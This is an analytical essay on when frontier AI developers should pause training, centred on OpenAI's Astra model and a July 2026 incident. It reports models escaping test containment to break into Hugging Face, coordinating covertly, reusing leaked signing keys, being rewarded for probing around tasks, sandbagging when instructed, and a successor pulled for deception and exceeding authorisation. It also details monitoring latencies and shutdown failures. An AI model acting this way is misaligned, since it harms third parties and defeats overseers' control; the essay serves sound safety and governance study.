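The least certain number is the 2% chance of disaster. If it were 0.2%, the developer would need to be certain of the danger before a pause was worth its cost, and if it were 20%, a 1% suspicion would be enough. Nobody has good data on how often an inadequately protected frontier model causes a catastrophe, so the formula can't settle disagreements about this number, but people can use it to see that they disagree about the odds of disaster and not about the test. The formula also counts a dollar of delay the same as a dollar of damage, although a company can often make up for a delay and nobody can undo a large loss of life.

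### Who has to prove what

In practice, developers usually follow a rule about the burden of proof rather than estimate q. Under a lenient rule, they pause training once a test has shown that the model is dangerous, while under a strict rule they pause unless a test has ruled danger out.

Suppose again that a safe model succeeds 10% of the time and a dangerous one 30%. The lenient developer stops only if a safe model would have less than a 5% chance of scoring so high. The strict developer continues only if a dangerous model would have less than a 5% chance of scoring so low.

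| Attempts | Rule | Successes that stop training | False alarms (safe model stopped) | Missed alarms (dangerous model continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lenient | 4 or more | 1.3% | 65% |
| 10 | Strict | 1 or more | 65% | 2.8% |
| 40 | Lenient | 8 or more | 4% | 6% |
| 40 | Strict | 7 or more | 10% | 2.4% |

With ten attempts, the lenient developer misses most dangerous models and the strict one stops most safe ones. With forty attempts, their rules lead to almost the same decisions. The burden of proof therefore matters most when evidence is limited, as it normally is halfway through a training run.

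The strict rule also gives developers a reason to test more, since more testing gets rid of most false alarms, while the lenient rule lets them reduce alarms by testing less or using worse tools. This is the best argument for the strict rule, because the developer runs the tests and knows far more about them than anyone else.

Applied literally, the strict rule would stop all training because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, no test can put a firm upper bound on a model's abilities. A developer that adopts the rule therefore has to say how much doubt it will accept.

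OpenAI leans towards the strict rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August 2026, and by September it had enough evidence to conclude that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI handles alarms from its monitoring software similarly. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

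With a *safety case*, the developer must justify proceeding even if no test has raised an alarm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

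### Responses short of a full stop

A developer unsure about a result has options besides continuing or stopping. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, aims to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The easiest response is to rerun the test, perhaps with outside experts or better tools. The developer has to decide whether to continue training in the meantime. Meta's policy, which METR quotes, is to pause development of a model that appears to uniquely enable a catastrophic threat scenario while the company investigates whether there are other barriers to that scenario.

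Reruns are easy to abuse. Suppose three or more successes in ten attempts trigger an alarm. A model with a true success rate of 30% reaches that threshold 62% of the time. If the developer reruns every test that reaches the threshold and lets a second score below it replace the first, the model has to reach the threshold twice, and the chance of an alarm falls to 38%. To avoid this, the developer should fix the number of extra attempts in advance and count all the attempts together.

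**Restricting internal use** keeps the model away from company systems and stops staff from relying on it, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft or make an RL environment safer. To address those risks, the developer can **move work to stricter environments**. OpenAI reports in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

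The developer can also **train only at small scale**. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Small runs give the developer evidence it would not get from a complete stop, but it still has to extrapolate from them to a large run.

If none of this is enough, it can **stop the run**, which it must be able to do quickly. IT之家 (2026), reporting on OpenAI's safety policy, describes a "Control Room" that can halt model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command.

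To compare a partial response with a full stop, suppose stricter environments cost $40 million and prevent 80% of the harm in the earlier example. A full stop still costs $200 million and prevents all of it.

| Probability that the model is beyond the safeguards | Net benefit of stricter environments | Net benefit of a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$24 million | −$180 million |
| 5% | +$40 million | −$100 million |
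| 30% | +$440 million | +$400 million |
| 60% | +$920 million | +$1,000 million |

Stricter environments are worth using once the probability exceeds 2.5%, and stopping the run completely is better above 40%. At the 49% that followed three successes in ten, the developer should stop the run. But the 80% is an optimistic assumption if the model has just beaten its forecast, because the engineers may have designed the new environments for a weaker model.

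### Who decides, and under what pressure

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a deeper investigation. The framework calls for a holistic judgment of all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine the decision.

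The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision.

The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI is about to deploy, which leaves a gap for training pauses. It also covers a mid-development checkpoint if forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release, but a model far more capable than forecast is the most likely to miss this review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It adds that the Safety Advisory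 Group "may" review the company's determinations, which leaves open how often it does.

It is also unclear how much independent expertise the decision-makers have. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Other companies' published rules are less specific about stopping a run. According to the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve the safety case before the company deploys a model that has reached a critical capability level. This rule covers deployment, and the passages do not name the people who give the approval. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause when it sees fit, as it did in November.

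The person deciding whether to pause works for the company that pays for the delay, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 10%. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, a purely self-interested decision-maker would need to be certain of the danger before pausing. This incentive can affect the decision even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent months on a run will look much harder for faults in a test result that would stop it than in one that would let it continue.

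In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressures would help determine how long such efforts lasted and how robust they were. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, so pausing can sometimes be in a company's commercial interest.

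Competition can also change the standard. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. California alleges in a lawsuit that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested that claim.

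Outside assessors could make it harder to explain away a bad result. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to material including checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will focus on the company's largest RL run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. He quotes terms from one of them, Apollo Research, that let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

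## OpenAI's Astra model, August and September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because tests suggested it might have reached the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But OpenAI had already halted some work because of a security incident involving other models, and its public statements often discuss the two together.

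### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with their safeguards lowered, when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was normal but that the models' capability had changed.

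The models were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which requires turning known software flaws into working attacks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Copies of the models that were stuck on these tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems and shared what they found with one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

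OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, but Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from Astra's family found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator login. A model closely related to Astra had therefore shown signs of this kind of ability 19 days before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra itself.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May one of its teams saw a model using the improvised message board and other models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the company rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests without its security leaders knowing what the message board meant. The main break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16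 July, and four days later OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

杨 reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted OpenAI had not applied its monitoring tools to this test because it had underestimated the system. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as writing that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since the engineers made it after they knew what had happened.

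The underestimate did more damage than an ordinary forecasting error because OpenAI used its estimates of risk to decide what to monitor. It had concentrated its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the most dangerous activities, and did not monitor every test. Because OpenAI underestimated the research model, it left out the monitoring that could have shown the estimate was wrong.

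Training had probably contributed to the behaviour too. In one RL run that fed into the research model, the model increasingly probed its surroundings for ways around a task, and sometimes received a reward for succeeding. This helps explain why OpenAI paused RL rather than only repairing the test environment. In July, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* praised the company for disclosing the incident but argued that better isolation would not be enough, because stronger models would keep finding new ways out. He thought OpenAI had to fix the training process, but that nobody yet knew how to do so.

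### Four weeks from suspicion to release

In response to the incident, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work before letting it restart. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

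The Astra result came in the same week. OpenAI had tested the model for a few days and found large advances in hacking and multi-step programming. On the night of 6 August, after considering these results and experts' views, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it announced this the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security standard |
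| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in RL for its latest models intended for deployment, and a continuing hold on its largest planned RL run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

On 18 August a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that OpenAI had given no timetable for resuming it. Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety work, said OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*. The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

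The longest hold mainly delayed Astra's successors, although the two-week pause did cover some of Astra's own training. The Straits Times described the large run as the one that would produce Astra, but in its September account, OpenAI says that it held back the larger runs for future versions of Astra. Chief executive Sam Altman's comments in August fit OpenAI's account. According to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), he still expected to release a new model soon and said that the pause would affect later releases. A delay to later versions would also explain how OpenAI could begin releasing Astra only six days after the large run restarted.

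Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI released the model but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also disclosed that, even after the pause, Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also do badly on a test without being caught when instructed to, so a low score from one of its successors will be harder to trust. OpenAI did not find that Astra had done this on its own initiative, and in the company's tests it broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

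### The evidence for the Critical level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks that use them, all without human help. The second is to devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal. A *hardened* system or target has extra protections against attack.

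The 7 August announcement contained no test scores. OpenAI published most of its evidence in September, in its statement on the designation and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence of its ability because it may have memorised some of the answers. The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The newer version of the test was more informative because Astra found two previously unknown flaws and combined them in a working attack. Its training data can't have included reports of those flaws.

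The best evidence comes from longer trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find a way to break into the browser. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a similar trial on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account.

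Sandbox Bench, a less prominent test, may be more relevant to a pause. It contains 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses as a first layer of containment around its models. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI stresses that its security doesn't depend on this layer, because other layers lie behind it, so Astra's 45% score doesn't mean it could escape from 45% of real test environments. Still, the test directly compares a model's ability with part of the developer's safeguards, and a developer needs that comparison when deciding whether to pause.

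Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra before release, saw a similar jump. On tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The gain was largest on the tasks that Irregular had predicted would be easy:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

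In a separate set of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

The published evidence comes close to meeting the definition of Critical but does not clearly meet all of it. The first condition requires success against *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successful trials on one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested many more systems, but the successful attacks were not on fully hardened ones. The evidence may fit the second condition better, since the experts gave Astra a goal and no guidance, but someone still has to decide whether its strategies were new. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the finding follows the first condition.

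This would be a serious weakness if OpenAI had needed proof of the Critical level before acting, but on 7 August it needed only reasonable doubt that the model was below that level. The September evidence shows that the doubt was well founded. The UK AI Security Institute's later result also supports the decision, because both Astra models solved its Zero Energy network and so came closer to the end-to-end attack described in the second condition, although the network lacked some real defences. A developer that required such evidence before acting would have released Astra nearly three months before the institute published this result on 1 December.

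### How well the case fits the procedure

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* is the closest thing to a public forecast. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company expected progress to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. This was sensible, and OpenAI did treat a model as High for the first time in February 2026. But OpenAI gave no expected score, interval or date, and did not say when a model might become Critical.

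The puzzles would have been a poor basis for such a forecast, and OpenAI has since retired its internal ones because they are saturated.

杨 reports that Altman said capabilities had improved faster than researchers expected. OpenAI hasn't published any forecast it made for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far the model exceeded expectations. It's also unclear whether the safeguards were merely late or the company had planned for a weaker model. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI says it defined its stronger security requirements only in the weeks after the July incident.

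OpenAI tested Astra during development, but it has not said which checkpoint it tested, how far training had progressed or whether it had set the test date in advance. The test probably came late, since release began 27 days after the announcement. By then, Astra had most of the ability that the procedure is meant to detect early.

The system card mentions that, in a biology test, some unfinished versions of a model inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one right answer. So OpenAI does test unfinished models, but it has not published a series of hacking scores from Astra's training. With such a series, outsiders could see whether Astra's hacking ability grew steadily or jumped, and whether a test a month earlier would have given more warning.

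**The pauses.** OpenAI's statements link its pauses to different causes:

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | The July incident |
| RL for the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | The incident, according to the September account. The August account mentions the incident and Astra together |
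| Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's test results |
| The largest planned RL run | Safeguards and evidence of alignment not yet sufficient, after both events |

The dates suggest that the Astra result did not cause the two-week RL pause. The Straits Times reported on 18 August that OpenAI had resumed this training under tighter controls, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results might have contributed, but according to the September account, OpenAI paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the training infrastructure.

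The halt to Astra work on 7 August best fits the description of a capability-triggered pause. It followed directly from a test, and OpenAI let each piece of work resume once that work met a standard matched to the model's ability. The RL pause, which received more attention, looks mainly like a response to an incident. Altman, however, said that the slowdown came from a series of observations, including signs of misalignment to varying degrees, and not from any single event.

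OpenAI has not published a forecast, a series of scores, the exact dates of the two-week pause, the size of the runs it stopped or the scores it had on 6 August. Its system card gives numerical alarm levels for several biology tests, such as 0.600 on one that involves predicting which virus shells will assemble properly, but none for the hacking tests that led to the Critical designation. OpenAI has also kept the full report on Astra's safeguards internal. It has a good reason to withhold some of this, since attackers could use details of its defences or of flaws that the owners haven't repaired, but that reason doesn't apply to the date the pause began.

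### The dispute over what the case shows

One explanation is that the policy worked. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when its models were far from this level, and used it in August 2026 to slow a model it badly wanted to release. It acted on a doubt, made it public within a day and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Altman presented the RL pause in the same way. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

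The framework deserves some credit for the Astra decision, but it did not prevent the July incident. The research model behind that incident was never meant for release, and a policy focused on models nearing deployment can easily miss one like it. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The framework's rule about halting development also did not stop all work on Astra, because OpenAI let work continue where it judged that the new standard was already met. That may have been a reasonable way to apply the rule, but only OpenAI decided whether the standard was met.

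A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was reacting to embarrassment and outside pressure. It had missed warnings for weeks, one of its models had broken into another company, and more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders had also warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. TechSpot notes that OpenAI's 18 August announcement came little more than a week later. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said the incident had shown how urgent it was to bring safety up to the level of the models' capabilities.

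The incident clearly influenced the RL pause, whatever the company told reporters. Sanders's threat is a less convincing cause, because it came after Dalton had described the slowdown and probably after the announcement about Astra. OpenAI was reacting to more than embarrassment, because the break-in was also evidence, obtained by accident, that a model had become too capable for its safeguards. Carrying on unchanged after such a result would have been much more reckless than stopping for two weeks.

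The remaining objection is that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's account. Yicai collected comments from internet users who saw the claimed security improvements as a black box. Some suspected marketing, and one wondered whether safety pauses would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. A failed run is an implausible explanation for Astra, because OpenAI released the model within weeks and it did much better than its predecessor in Irregular's tests. It is harder to dismiss for the large RL run, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how that run was going. Marketing is even harder to rule out, because claiming that a model is dangerously capable can attract customers. However, OpenAI also restricted the ability it was supposedly advertising.

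The decision depended heavily on OpenAI's own staff. The company disputed the report that it had disbanded its risk assessment team, saying that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic also relied on its own judgement when it said it did not need a pause. It supported this with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Readers of the two companies' statements could not easily tell whether Anthropic was better protected or OpenAI was more cautious.

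Some of OpenAI's evidence should become easier to check. OpenAI reported the unknown flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, and once the maintainers have fixed and described them, other specialists can judge how difficult the attacks were. Irregular and the UK institute have already tested the finished model independently, but their results can't show what OpenAI expected of Astra before the tests, or whether an earlier checkpoint had given reason to stop training.

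## Strengthening safeguards during a pause and deciding to resume

During a pause, the developer has to work out which of the model's abilities the existing safeguards can't handle, build stronger safeguards, and show that they work against this model. Building them is not enough to justify resuming, because new safeguards may have faults of their own.

### Matching safeguards to abilities

Safeguards match a model's capabilities if, for each dangerous thing the model can now do, the developer can name the harm it could cause, the measure against that harm and the evidence that the measure works. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe harm through hacking if a malicious person used it or if it took unauthorised actions by itself.

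For the invented model that broke into a test server in seven out of ten attempts, the plan might look like this:

| What the model can do | Possible harm | Measure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into servers for anyone who has its weights | A thief uses a stolen copy for attacks | Tighter control over who and what can read or copy the weights | Hired security specialists try to take a dummy file and fail |
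| Find flaws in the software that isolates it | The model gets out of its training environment and into other people's systems | Several layers of isolation and no internet connection | Supervised copies of the model try to get out and fail |
| Work on an attack for hours without help | A break-in goes on for a long time before anyone notices | Monitoring that can stop the run | Staged break-ins trigger an alert, and staff stop them in time |
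| Break in somewhere as a shortcut when its task is too hard | Training rewards the shortcut and makes it more common | Better scoring of tasks, and training to respect limits | In smaller runs, the model leaves tempting targets alone even when it can't do its task |

The last column is the easiest to neglect. A developer that has installed a new network filter has no evidence that the filter works until something as capable as the model has tried hard to get past it.

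The developer also has to allow for how much the model will improve after training resumes. Suppose tests showed that the model could complete four-hour hacking jobs when the run stopped, but the tests may understate its ability by half. If ability doubles every four months and the run has two months left, the finished model might manage jobs of 4 × 2 × 2^(2/4), or about 11 hours, and safeguards built for four-hour jobs would be too weak.

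### The main kinds of work

A paused run's checkpoint is as useful to a thief as it was before the pause, so the weights need protection immediately. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. They advise developers to give each AI agent only the access its task requires, and to watch especially closely any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

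Isolation limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves. In August OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for research jobs that run model-written code. It also designed its new network controls so that breaching one part would not be enough to reach the internet. By November OpenAI had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access.

Adding weak layers of isolation gives only limited protection. A model that could break each of three layers half the time would get out in one attempt in eight, and more often if the layers shared a flaw. Layers are most useful when monitoring alerts staff that the first one has been broken, because they can then act while the model is still working on the others.

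**Alignment evidence from smaller runs** should show whether training is rewarding the wrong behaviour before the developer trains at full scale. In the smaller runs that OpenAI continued in August, engineers could study how the models behaved and adjust the scoring. But small runs can miss rare behaviour. If a model happens to break in and get rewarded for it once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including a break-in. A run of a million attempts will include about ten, and probably more, since each reward makes another break-in more likely.

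Engineers can partly make up for this by planting opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and put tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. This result is encouraging, although a model that recognised the trap would also have left the targets alone.

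### OpenAI's monitoring system

The rules OpenAI announced in August require monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, the company extended this requirement to any use of the model with tools.

The system starts with detectors that use little computation to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

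By October OpenAI had changed some of this. It now sends activity from frontier RL runs directly to an AI reviewer instead of screening it with cheap detectors first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Where OpenAI still uses the detectors, it also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear for further review, which lets it estimate how much they miss. If the detectors cleared 100,000 sessions and reviewers found two real problems in a random 5,000 of them, there would probably be about forty in total.

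OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity, so stopping a model can take an hour from detection. In October, the delay from the model's first bad action could be longer because the AI reviewer checked RL runs only at the end of each turn or when an agent summarised its earlier work. OpenAI was moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would bring the longest delay to about an hour and a half if everything worked.

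An hour and a half looks adequate against the attacks seen so far. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left staff more than a day to act, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time to break through the UK institute's hardened network from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and three more reductions by the same proportion would bring it below 45 minutes. The developer therefore has to shorten its response time as models get faster.

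When a research model escaped on 20 September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Detection was twice as fast as the target, but stopping the run took far longer than the 30 minutes staff were allowed.

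OpenAI later introduced Control Room, with its 35-second limit, to make stopping more reliable. Each research job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. When a monitor or a person withdraws permission, the software stops producing output for that job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system does not rely on the researchers' code, which changes too often to be a good place for a safety control. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all the jobs that depend on it.

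### What monitoring adds to a ten-week run

OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference computation it covers. *Inference* means running a model to produce output. An RL run alternates between inference, when the model attempts tasks, and updates to the weights. If a share s of the run's computation goes on monitored inference, and the monitoring uses the same processors, a run planned for ten weeks will take

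$$10 \times (1 + 0.2\,s)\ \text{weeks}$$

| Share of computation spent on monitored inference | Time needed to finish the run | Training completed if the run stops after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.8 weeks | 9.3 weeks' worth |
| 70% | 11.4 weeks | 8.8 weeks' worth |
| 100% | 12 weeks | 8.3 weeks' worth |

The developer can avoid the delay by buying or borrowing more processors. Pretraining is hardly affected because it involves almost no inference. At the other extreme, the extra two weeks would be as long as OpenAI's RL pause in August, and the developer would lose another two weeks on every later run of the same length.

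False alarms also add a little delay. If one stopped the run for four hours every week, the delay over ten weeks would be 40 hours, or less than two days. OpenAI says the overhead of monitoring varies substantially between kinds of work, so 20% is only a rough guide for any particular run.

### Deciding to resume

The developer should write its criteria for resuming before it starts strengthening the safeguards. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the criteria at whatever level the new safeguards reach.

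For the invented model, the developer might require that 300 supervised copies of the latest checkpoint all fail to get out of the training environment. That result would let the developer be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 1%. This bound would be too weak for a run with a million attempts if every copy were trying to escape, but in normal training most are not. The developer might also require an alert within 15 minutes in at least 95 of 100 staged break-ins, and a complete stop within five minutes of the alert in ten unannounced drills. The criteria should also state the highest ability the safeguards are meant to withstand, so that everyone knows when permission to train ends.

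The people who try to break the safeguards should not be the ones who built them, since builders tend to look for the faults they have already thought of. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models as attackers, which try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. The company's September guidelines recommend attacking the isolation with checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This tests the safeguards against something close to the model they have to contain, but if they fail, a capable model that was instructed to escape will have done so. The US agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems.

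**Restarting in stages** limits the damage if the tests missed something. OpenAI restarted in stages in August, and when it moved Astra work to stricter environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, which could help with all later work. A cautious developer would also start a large run with only a few copies of the model working at once and increase the number after several days without incident. The US agencies recommend checking, before any agents restart, that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. A realistic check of the shutdown mechanism might have revealed the fault that appeared on 20 September.

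The developer should run a new capability test soon after training resumes, perhaps within a week. The old scores apply only to the checkpoint where training stopped, and the model may improve at a different rate if the developer changed the training tasks or their scoring during the pause. If the new score implies more ability than the new safeguards can withstand, the developer has to pause again.

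It should also repeat the alignment tests, because good results from one model are weak evidence of how the next will behave. In September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

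### Safety cases for training

The developer combines this evidence into a single argument, called a safety case. For the invented model, the main claim might be that four more weeks of training will not cause serious harm, supported by narrower claims, such as that the model can't escape unnoticed and that staff can stop it in time. Each claim would need evidence. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, for example that the model behaved the same way in the drills as it does in ordinary training. Critics could then challenge a specific assumption instead of arguing about whether the run feels safe.

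OpenAI wants documentation of alignment training, isolation and monitoring before any frontier RL run continues. Under its September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this recognition blocks the run. The automatic graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as badly as before, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

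The review process is stricter than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. After the training team writes the safety case, a different staff member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a newly discovered flaw undermines the safety case.

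Individual vetoes are an improvement because one unconvinced person can stop a run without persuading the others. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The senior leader responsible for a run is also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to be careful, but possibly also to describe an incident as minor.

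When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice. By November, it required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj. The link makes it harder to run an unreviewed job, but it can't show whether a review was any good. The guidelines cover only RL training, so the company needs separate checks before staff or customers use a model. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

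Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the plan would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts it would be enough. He has good reason to separate the plan from its implementation, since a rushed safety case by people who have already decided to resume would satisfy most of the formal requirements.

### How the decision to resume goes wrong

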